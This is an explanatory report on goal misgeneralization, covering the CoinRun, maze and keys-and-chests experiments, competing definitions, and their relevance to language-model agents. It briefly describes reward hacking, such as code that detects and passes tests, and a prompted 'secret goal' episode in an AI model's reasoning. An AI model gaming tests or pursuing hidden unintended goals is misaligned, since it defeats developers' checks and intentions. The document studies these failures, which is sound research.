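# Goal misgeneralization from procedurally generated RL games to language-model agents

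## Training, reward and the games used to test generalization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the training signal was correct. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently.

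The example is now used well beyond games research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI capabilities and risks for policymakers, uses it to explain how an AI model can end up with a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions. Whether an arcade game can support that explanation depends partly on how the agent learned, and partly on how differently developers build the language models that now cause most of the concern.

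### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, which returns a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent learns by trial and error rather than from examples of correct moves.

An owner teaching a dog to fetch a red slipper gives it a biscuit every time it brings the slipper and at no other time. The biscuit is the reward. The dog develops a set of habits for responding to what it sees. This is called a policy, a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In CoinRun, the agent observes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and the policy is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns the image into a choice of move.

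Now suppose the slipper always lies by the front door. The dog may have learned the intended goal, which is to bring the slipper, or a proxy goal, such as bringing whatever is lying by the front door. Both goals earn the same biscuits as long as the slipper stays there. The link between door and slipper is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the training data but not in general.

One day the slipper is in the kitchen and an umbrella is by the door. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. It is also a distinguishing situation, because fetching the slipper and fetching whatever is by the door now require different behaviour. If the dog brings back the umbrella, that is goal misgeneralization, because it can still walk, carry and return but is pursuing the wrong goal. If it froze in the hall and fetched nothing, that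 would be a capability failure. If the owner had given it biscuits for fetching any object, the problem would be reward misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that reward misspecification does not explain the coin agent's behaviour, because the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin.

The dog gets the same biscuits whichever of the two goals it learns, so which one it learns depends on the dog. Dogs see red poorly, so "by the door" may be easier to learn than "the red one". A learning system's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is its inductive bias. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both score well in training but behave differently on new inputs. Which one training arrives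 at depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from.

The dog example is misleading in one respect, because a dog presumably wants its biscuit, while nothing in the argument so far requires a neural network to want anything. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as carrying out that task well, whatever is happening inside the system. This definition is enough to describe what went wrong with the coin. Some philosophers hold that having a goal also requires an internal representation of it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) sets out their view and then looks for such representations in language models.

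### Why CoinRun has so many levels

CoinRun's designers were studying a different problem, memorization. For years, reinforcement learning researchers had tested their agents on the same games they trained them on, most often a standard set of Atari games. An agent can do very well on that kind of test by memorizing a sequence of moves, but the sequence stops working when the layout changes. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents which had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed catastrophically on the eleventh.

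Their remedy was procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed according to a set of rules. With about four billion possible seeds, researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another it has never seen. In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of the level and the coin is at the far right. Nearly everything in between varies, including the number of sections, their length and height, and the number of obstacles. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The episode ends when the character collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps, and the coin is the only source of reward.

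Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new level every time, about two million in all. They were surprised by how much the agents memorized. With the better of their two basic network designs, an agent trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. Training on 500 levels raised the score on new levels to 80%, and training on 4,000 raised it to 96%. The agent with unlimited levels solved 98% of both its training levels and new ones.

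The Procgen suite extended the approach to 16 games, with CoinRun as the first. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents were learning a skill in each game or approximately memorizing particular trajectories. In one experiment, they trained agents on levels in a fixed order, and in most of the games the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on old ones.

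The Procgen paper lists what the CoinRun generator controls: the number and type of platform sections, the crates, and the location and type of the obstacles. The list does not include the coin's position. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right-hand wall will get practically the same score on every held-out level. The 98% result was therefore good evidence that the agent could cope with unfamiliar terrain, but no evidence about which goal it was pursuing.

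The coin's fixed position hardly mattered for the game's original purpose, since the coin marked the end of the level. The 2019 CoinRun paper also includes a harder variant, however, with several coins placed at random across the platforms, and the cheese in Procgen's maze game appears in a different place each time.

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the screen masked out to find a lower bound for the scores. In CoinRun, the blind policy scored 5 out of 10, which means it reached the coin in about half its attempts. This is only weak evidence of how far an agent can get in CoinRun without seeing the coin, because a blind policy also scores 4 or 5 in the maze game, where the position of the cheese is unpredictable.

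Langosco and colleagues concluded that the diversity of Procgen's levels was not sufficient, and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Training on many levels can teach an agent to handle new layouts, but if the object it is rewarded for reaching is in the same place in every level, the agent can earn the reward by learning to go to that place rather than to seek the object.

### How developers make a language-model agent

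The coin agent was trained on one game with one reward. A language model goes through several kinds of training before anyone gives it a task, and it could learn an unintended goal during any of them.

A model is first pretrained for weeks or months to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, which produces a base model. This stage has no coin to reach or other task to succeed at, but predicting human writing well requires understanding what people want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a reference, not knowing that the ex-colleague is after the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what both of them want. On their account, pretraining leaves a model able to simulate a huge number of characters with many different aims.

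Evidence suggests that what a model reads about AI during pretraining affects its later behavior. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 1% of the data, reduced that to 9%. Further training narrowed the gap but did not close it. These are multiple-choice answers from fairly small models, which differ from an agent's actions over a long task. Still, because the comparison was controlled, it is good evidence that models already have behavioral tendencies when pretraining ends. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports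 this with evidence from inside the OLMo-3 model, where patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Researchers could still use these patterns to steer the finished models.

Fine-tuning is all the training that comes after pretraining. In some of it, the model sees sample answers and learns to produce more like them. It can pick up a goal from whatever the samples have in common. If every helpful answer in the set is also long, the model may learn to aim for length instead of helpfulness.

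The rest of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This stage is the most like CoinRun, and it leaves the same ambiguity about what the reward has taught. It also allows reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. For example, a model that writes code to detect the tests and pass them is exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which the CoinRun agent did not do.

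Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. Marks and colleagues think it mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many learned in pretraining. They describe an experiment in which researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, mentioning a secret goal it must not reveal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any of the model's fine-tuning encouraged making paperclips, which is a common goal of rogue machines in stories about AI. Because the opening all but prompted the model to invent a secret goal, the episode is poor evidence that the model was pursuing one, but it is better evidence that the paperclip idea came from pretraining. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour.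 Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the idea, raises the question of whether fine-tuning might also instil goals that belong to no character, and adds that the scale of fine-tuning grew substantially during 2025.

The last step involves no training. Developers put the model in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can take an action, see the result and take another. The resulting language-model agent receives its task in ordinary words, whereas nobody could tell the coin agent to get the coin. But an instruction can be vague, or can conflict with something the model learned earlier. When such an agent does something unintended, the source may be the text it was first trained on, the examples, the scoring or the request itself, and its behaviour will often fit more than one of these.

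### The worry that came before the experiments

Before the coin result, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had raised the possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that correct rewards might not be enough. Training selects a system by its output. In their notation, it searches for the parameters θ that maximize O_base(π_θ), where O_base is the objective the designers wrote down and π_θ is the policy those parameters produce. The system may have an objective of its own, O_mesa. Training can influence O_mesa only through the behaviour it produces, so any O_mesa that produces good behaviour in training will be accepted.

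"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might pursue either goal. The paper uses "outer alignment" for the task of making the written objective match the designers' intentions, and "inner alignment" for the task of making the system's own objective match the written one.

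Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument concerned only systems that search internally through possible plans and rate them against an explicit objective. Behaviour alone does not make something such a system, since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. They offered theory rather than experiments because they expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced machines than those of the time. The coin agent later provided a concrete case of abilities carrying over to new conditions while the goal did not. That result did not depend on showing that the network was searching through plans, so it is evidence for a weaker claim than the one that had worried people.

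Most of the systems now at issue are language-model agents, and three questions about them remain open. The first is whether, when such an agent pursues something its designers did not intend, the cause is the same as in the coin game or something else, such as a faulty reward. The second is whether pretraining on a wide range of text, in which coins appear in many different places, breaks the misleading correlations that were built into the games. The third is how much an agent that learned to run to the right can show about systems so different from it.

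## What the CoinRun and maze agents did

Langosco and colleagues released a first version of their experiments in 2021 and presented them at ICML in 2022. They adapted four games from the Procgen suite: CoinRun, two mazes, and a hunt for keys and chests. In each game, they trained an agent and then tested it on levels where they had changed one feature. Except in one CoinRun experiment, that feature had stayed the same throughout training. The agents did not learn during the tests.

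### Training the coin agent

The coin agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic takes the same screen as input and estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a run of moves more likely if it brings more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it brings less. It also limits how far the policy can shift in one update, so that a single lucky run cannot overturn what the agent has learned.

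The critic's estimate influences the actor's choice of moves only through training, so the actor may choose moves that the estimate would not favor.

In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the actor and the critic shared a network that processed the image. The agent chose each move from the current frame alone, with no memory of earlier ones. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10. The algorithm discounted rewards by 0.1% for each time step of delay, so a coin 100 steps away counted for about 9.05. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

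Because touching the coin ended the episode, the agent had no experience of what came afterward. It had never needed to turn back for a coin it had passed, or been at the end wall with time left in the episode.

In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. In the conference version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues report that the agent's tendency to run past the coin held across ten training runs with different random seeds, as did the behaviour in their other experiments.

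Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and show it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in plain view behind it. An agent in that position can stay there until time runs out, even though it has survived every obstacle and would only have to walk back a short distance to reach the coin.

In their ICML talk slides, Langosco and colleagues compare the coin result with a capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images. Both changes are distribution shifts, but moving the coin doesn't impair the agent's ability to run and jump.

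### Counting the misses

An agent that only runs right will still hit many of the randomly placed coins, because they lie in its path. The average score is therefore a poor guide to what the agent has learned, so Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure instead. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it missed the coin but reached the end. They measured capability failures on levels like those used in training and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, so adding the two rates does not show how often the agent succeeded.

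The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0 to 20%. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. One early reader of the 2021 graph estimated that it fell to about a third of its former rate. Larger shares reduced it further.

The same reader noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share rose. The reader's guess, a reasonable one, was that a few misplaced coins are enough to teach an agent that running right doesn't always work, but not enough to make it good at the more complicated alternative. If so, part of the improvement in the agent's goal came with a loss of skill.

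The graph also includes a baseline, which is how often an agent running right would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Such an agent would still bump into the coin some of the time. If seeing the coin had no effect on the real agent, it would miss the coin at the baseline rate.

In fact its rate was lower, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level, so seeing the coin made some difference to what the agent did. But the agent need not have been seeking the coin, since a slight pull towards nearby coins would be enough to produce the gap. The gap could also arise if seeing the coin made the agent stall more often, because a miss counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent goes on to reach the end of the level.

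Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, a crude program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected the coin in 55.50%.

After checking the trained agent's behaviour, Armstrong and colleagues attributed its advantage of 3.63 percentage points over the crude program to its avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Because it was better at staying alive, the advantage is not evidence that it wanted the coin. The invisible coin is a better test of whether the agent responds to coins, because it compares the agent with itself rather than with a program that is less skilful as well as blind. Armstrong and colleagues' score differs considerably from the one in Langosco and colleagues' graph, and they report that one of the earlier paper's authors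 confirmed the use of a different baseline.

Their paper mainly presented a remedy, a proprietary method called ACE. The ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. From this it formed two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the correct one, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps using its own estimate of that reward. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

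The ACE agent turned back for the coin where the ordinary agent kept jumping at the wall, yet its collection rate was only 16 percentage points higher than that of a program that moves right at random. Anyone looking only at the collection rate could easily underestimate how differently the two agents behave.

### DeepMind's replication

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the coin experiment with a different agent, which used the V-MPO learning algorithm and a network with memory. They used about 100 million training levels and averaged their results over ten random seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. As before, an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle.

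In Shah and colleagues' published videos, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end and stays there until the episode times out with no reward. They chose some of these videos by hand but also posted a randomly selected set.

They also tried an invisible coin, and this time the original agent earned nearly the same average reward as with a visible one, which suggests that it collected coins only by running into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent did somewhat better than their coin-blind baseline, so seeing the coin had a weak effect on it. Both findings can hold, because the agents had different networks and training algorithms, and one team measured average reward while the other measured the rate of misses. Neither agent went out of its way to get a visible coin.

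Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position in training, but they moved most of the coins a short distance, while Langosco and colleagues had moved a few coins to anywhere in the level. In their most striking case, Shah and colleagues placed each coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way through the level, the last being its original position. An agent trained on these levels collected coins wherever they appeared in the test, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

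This is stronger evidence of a change of goal than the 2% result, because an agent trained on coins in every part of the level might have learned to deal with each part separately. An agent that picks up coins near the start after seeing them only near the end has learned something about coins.

### What the network valued

The coin agent's habit of running past coins was puzzling because earlier research had suggested that a network trained on the same game valued them. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun. They split its internal activity into separate patterns, or features, and labelled each one by looking at the screens that activated it most. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's number. One feature appeared to detect coins, and seeing a coin appeared to raise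 the number.

Langosco and colleagues first checked whether Hilton's agent had the same problem. They ran the published model on levels with moved coins, and it behaved just as theirs did. It ran to the end of the level and hit the coin only by accident. Another team had trained the model for another purpose, so the result could not be a quirk of Langosco and colleagues' own training code. The result also shows how an analysis on training levels can mislead, since the agent had features that looked like an interest in coins but did not pursue coins.

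They then applied the same tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no feature now picked out coins cleanly. Several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team concluded that the network's sensitivity to coins depended on their surroundings, but could not say how.

Hilton, who had helped them with the tools, replied that the published model had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the test levels came from the Procgen version. The original shows grey squares in the top left of the screen that are missing from the later version. According to the documentation for the Procgen software, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the older game painted velocity information onto the picture and the newer one does not, which makes the newer one significantly harder. The test levels therefore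 differed from the training levels in two ways, with a moved coin and no velocity display. Hilton pointed out that weights for both versions were available, so the team could separate the two effects.

The team had used the levels with moved coins both to select the most important features and to measure their contributions. A coin feature could therefore have dropped off the list because its contribution had shrunk, even if it still contributed a little. Hilton also suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the levels with moved coins.

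Even a real fall in the coin's contribution could have two explanations. The network's lower layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or its upper layers might give less weight to the same response. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. The labels could also mislead, because the screens that activate a feature most strongly are extreme cases. A feature that is only slightly sensitive to coins can have coins in nearly all its top examples. Hilton had seen something similar in the 2020 work, where a feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws even though all its top examples contained a buzzsaw.

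These comments weaken the account of what was going on inside the network, but not the evidence of how the agent behaved. Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level.

In a simpler test for the conference paper, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

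Langosco and colleagues also mapped how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall affected the estimate at least as much as the coin did. The maps are hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appear to raise the estimate, and the researchers accept that the coin may have had some influence. The comparison of averages is better evidence, and it suggests that the critic had learned to treat the end of the level as the sign that reward was near.

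### Moving right or moving to the wall

An agent that runs to the end of the level might be moving right until something stops it, or it might be heading for the wall itself. These look identical in an ordinary level because the wall is what stops the agent. Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment to distinguish the two, although they did not think their main argument depended on the answer, since any plausible proxy goal would support it.

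The researchers changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. If it had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back.

In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been during training, and was lower once the character had gone through. The actor moved right even when this took the character away from where the critic's estimate was highest.

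Neither the actor nor the critic had learned to track the coin, and they had failed in different ways even though they trained together on the same rewards and shared most of a network. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the critic had learned to use the wall as a proxy for the coin, and the actor, which learned partly from the critic, had learned to move right as a proxy for reaching the wall.

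In this case, a prediction of the agent's behavior based on its critic would have been wrong. Correcting the critic might not correct the behavior, because the actor could still have learned something else.

Still, "move right" describes the agent's behaviour, not necessarily its aim. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the agent had never been in a position where stopping at the wall would have earned it anything. It may have kept moving right because it never learned to do anything else, rather than because it aimed to get further right.

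### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right-hand corner during training, an idea they took from Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization". When they later placed the cheese at random, as the game normally does, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

The maze agent retained a more impressive skill than the CoinRun agent did. Each maze has a different layout, so the mouse cannot reach the corner by repeating one action. It has to find a route through corridors it has never seen, and it did this competently even though the corner was the wrong destination.

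Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region in the corner and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This was somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guarantees finding the cheese once it can be in several places.

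DeepMind's coin agent and the maze agent were both trained with the object placed at varying positions near its original one. Varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere, but varying the cheese's position within a small area did not have the same effect.

The layout of the games may account for some of this. A CoinRun level runs from left to right, so the character passes through most of it on the way to the end and comes close to the coin wherever it is. In a maze, cheese in the lower left may be down a corridor that the mouse has no reason to enter if it is heading for the upper right. "Go to the corner, then look around for cheese" works on every training maze and fails on most of the others. The 2% result also involved coins scattered across the whole level, which rules out any equivalent habit. For these reasons,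 2% is not a good general estimate of how much variety an agent needs.

### Colour or shape

In the games so far, the agent learned the place where an object always appeared. It could not do this in the second maze, where Langosco and colleagues rewarded it for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random positions. They then tested the agent in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem, so it had to go by either shape or colour. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102), excluding cases in which the only way to the gem led through the red line.

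The 2021 version used different objects. The agent trained on a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, which again was the object with the same colour as in training.

This behavior counts as goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, but not if they wanted one that collects yellow things. Langosco and colleagues present the experiment in these conditional terms.

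A follow-up study, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, found that the agents' apparent preference for colour over shape can vary with the random seed used in training. The study trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. One agent, given the choice between a red line and a yellow gem, reached the gem first 81% of the time. Retraining it 100 times with different random seeds produced mostly agents that went for the gem, and a few that chose each object about half the time.

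When the experimenters then swapped the red line for a green one, many of the same agents went for the line. With a blue line, all of them went back to preferring the gem, and some became worse at reaching anything. A general preference for colour over shape would not depend on the colour of the line.

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. One grid is often enough to find the yellow line, so an agent can learn the task from the green grid alone. Such an agent can barely detect a red line but easily detects a yellow gem, so it goes to the gem. A green line and a yellow gem both show up in the green grid, so shape can then affect which one the agent chooses.

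The game's nine background textures also contributed, because they were not evenly spread across the three colours. When the experimenters replaced them with plain black and trained 100 new agents, the difference between red and green lines disappeared. The choice of grid does not explain everything, since some agents preferred a green line to a red line but also a red line to a yellow gem.

The random seed, which set the network's starting values and the order of the levels, could change which object an agent pursued. Given a choice between a green line and a gem, one agent went for the line and another for the gem, though both were fully competent and their training differed only in the seed. In another experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line on a black background, and only one of them preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. A researcher who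 trained only a hundred agents would probably not have seen this result.

This does not undermine the 89% figure, but the figure only describes how agents trained in one way chose between a red line and a yellow gem on those backgrounds. It is not evidence that neural networks prefer colour in general, and the result might well have been the opposite with a different line.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted the last game from a Procgen game called Heist, using an idea from Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. When it picks up a key, the key goes into an inventory. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

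During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and an agent that collected every key it could find would come across plenty of chests to use them on. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The rules and the reward were the same as in training.

The agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chests, although the extra keys could not increase its reward. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

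This case differs from the coin and the cheese because a key is a means to the reward, whereas running past a coin achieves nothing. The agent mistakenly kept collecting keys after it had enough. This often did little harm, because an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still earns the full reward, only later. One early reader wondered whether "collect every key, then open every chest" described the agent's goal better than hoarding.

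The game displays the keys in the agent's inventory at the top right of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those keys and left chests unopened. It had apparently mistaken them for more keys in the maze. This could be described as pursuing the wrong goal or as failing to understand the screen.

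## What counts as competently pursuing the wrong goal

Researchers have defined goal misgeneralization in at least three ways, and whether the agent that chased the keys in its own inventory had the wrong goal depends on the definition. All three are meant to cover the coin agent, but they differ on other cases.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization in a new environment if it earns low reward there and if, on average, assuming that it is pursuing some goal predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it is following a rule with no goal.

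The second condition comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems mechanically and others as if they were rational agents with beliefs and desires. The paper calls a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. A falling stone is a device because Newtonian physics predicts its curved path, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent even when it plays Go without searching through future moves, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. By that standard, the coin agent, which reacts to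 one frame at a time, could also count as an agent.

To turn this into a calculation, let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. Let R be a reward function it might be pursuing and d a device it might be. The weights η state how plausible each R or d was beforehand. Langosco and colleagues then define two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

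p_agt(τ) is a weighted average of the trajectory's probability under each candidate goal, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding average over candidate rules. The second condition holds if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. The same quantities indicate which goal the policy seems to have, because the probability of R given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of scripted behaviour rather than trained systems. Every square the system could reach was a candidate goal, and all were weighted equally. A candidate agent moves optimally towards its square except for occasional errors, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates. A candidate device's only input is the kind of cell directly in front of it.

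| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Odds, with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; policy goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for agent |
| Goal moved; policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for agent |
| Start moved; policy wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for device |
| Goal moved; policy goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 for agent |

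A lower number means a better explanation. If agent and device are equally likely beforehand, the odds for the second row are e^(30 − 14.1), or about eight million to one. For the wandering policy, the rounded numbers give a 0.047 probability that it is an agent. Langosco and colleagues report 0.0674 because they use unrounded values, which differ by about 2.6 instead of 3.

The mixtures classify a policy as an agent whether it goes to the old place or finds the new one, so they don't separate right goals from wrong ones, and low reward identifies the wrong goal instead.

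The grid was an easy test because each scripted path was either the shortest route or mostly random. The devices were also at a disadvantage, since a rule that doesn't take grid position as input can hardly predict a walk to a distant square. Orseau and colleagues point out that in a sufficiently general language for writing devices, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed amount to the description length, which would limit the margin between the two explanations. They regard agency as relative to the observer.

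Langosco and colleagues accept that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. They computed the mixtures only for the grid, so in CoinRun people have to judge whether the agent is pursuing a goal by watching it play. "Run right and jump over things" is not much longer than "get as far right as possible", so the coin agent is fairly similar to the thermostat. The maze agent is a better candidate for having a goal, because a list of rules for getting to the corner of any maze would be long, while the goal can be stated in a few words.

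### Adding the ability to do the intended task

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, for example by rewording its prompt or fine-tuning it on a little data. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

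Their simplest example involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In one past booking, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so the flight she chose ranks first. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, which also rank it first. Her other booking fits both sets of weights too. If the assistant settles on the second set, it will book her expensive night flights.

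Changing three numbers counts as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants. It is not capable of minimizing daytime flights, for example, because none of its three features records whether a flight is during the day.

The two definitions classify DeepMind's test with an invisible coin differently. The agent runs to the end of the level as skilfully as ever but earns little reward. This meets both of Langosco and colleagues' conditions, so it counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure, because a small amount of tuning can't teach an agent to head for something it can't see. Shah and colleagues' classification seems right, since an agent that had learned exactly the intended goal would have done no better.

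The colour-and-shape maze is harder to classify. An agent that finds the yellow line using only the green part of the image can barely detect a red one. If its designers wanted it to collect lines, whether it has the wrong goal or poor perception depends on how much retraining it would need to detect red lines. Shah and colleagues don't specify how little retraining counts as "quickly", and they call their account of capability provisional.

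### A causal definition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) needed a stricter definition for their proofs in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph showing how chance events and the agent's decisions affect its utility, and a distribution shift as an intervention on that graph. They define an agent as something that supplies a policy for every possible distribution. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal in each.

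Suppose an agent is trained on objective U over a set of distributions S. It goal-misgeneralizes on new distributions if it is robustly capable with respect to U on S, but on the new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility function Ũ and does very badly on U.

Friedl and colleagues call training ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution in S. They say Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some distribution, every optimal policy for Ũ is very poor for U. Their lemma applies to training methods that may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S. It states that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a method may produce an agent that goal-misgeneralizes.

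The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. U and Ũ have the same optimal policies on the training distributions, so this agent is also optimal for U there, and the method may produce it. On the distribution where U and Ũ diverge, the agent does very badly on U.

The lemma shows that correct reward can't rule out the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how often the wrong goal will result. Friedl and colleagues assume that training may produce any robustly capable agent, which sets aside the inductive bias that in practice makes some goals much more likely than others.

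Their definition is also too strict, because it requires exact ambiguity and so excludes the keys-and-chests game, where "collect every key" and "open every chest" call for different behaviour even in training. It is too loose as well, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same score makes every policy optimal. Taken literally, the definition counts an agent that acts at random in a new environment as capably pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues avoid this by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system scores nearly as well as possible, and Langosco and colleagues do so by comparing agents with devices.

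### Neighbouring failures

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by how much reward the unintended behaviour earns. It scores highly if the reward is misspecified and poorly if the goal has misgeneralized. The coin agent's goal had misgeneralized, because it ran past the coin to the wall and earned nothing there. If touching the wall had also earned it 10 points, the reward would have been misspecified.

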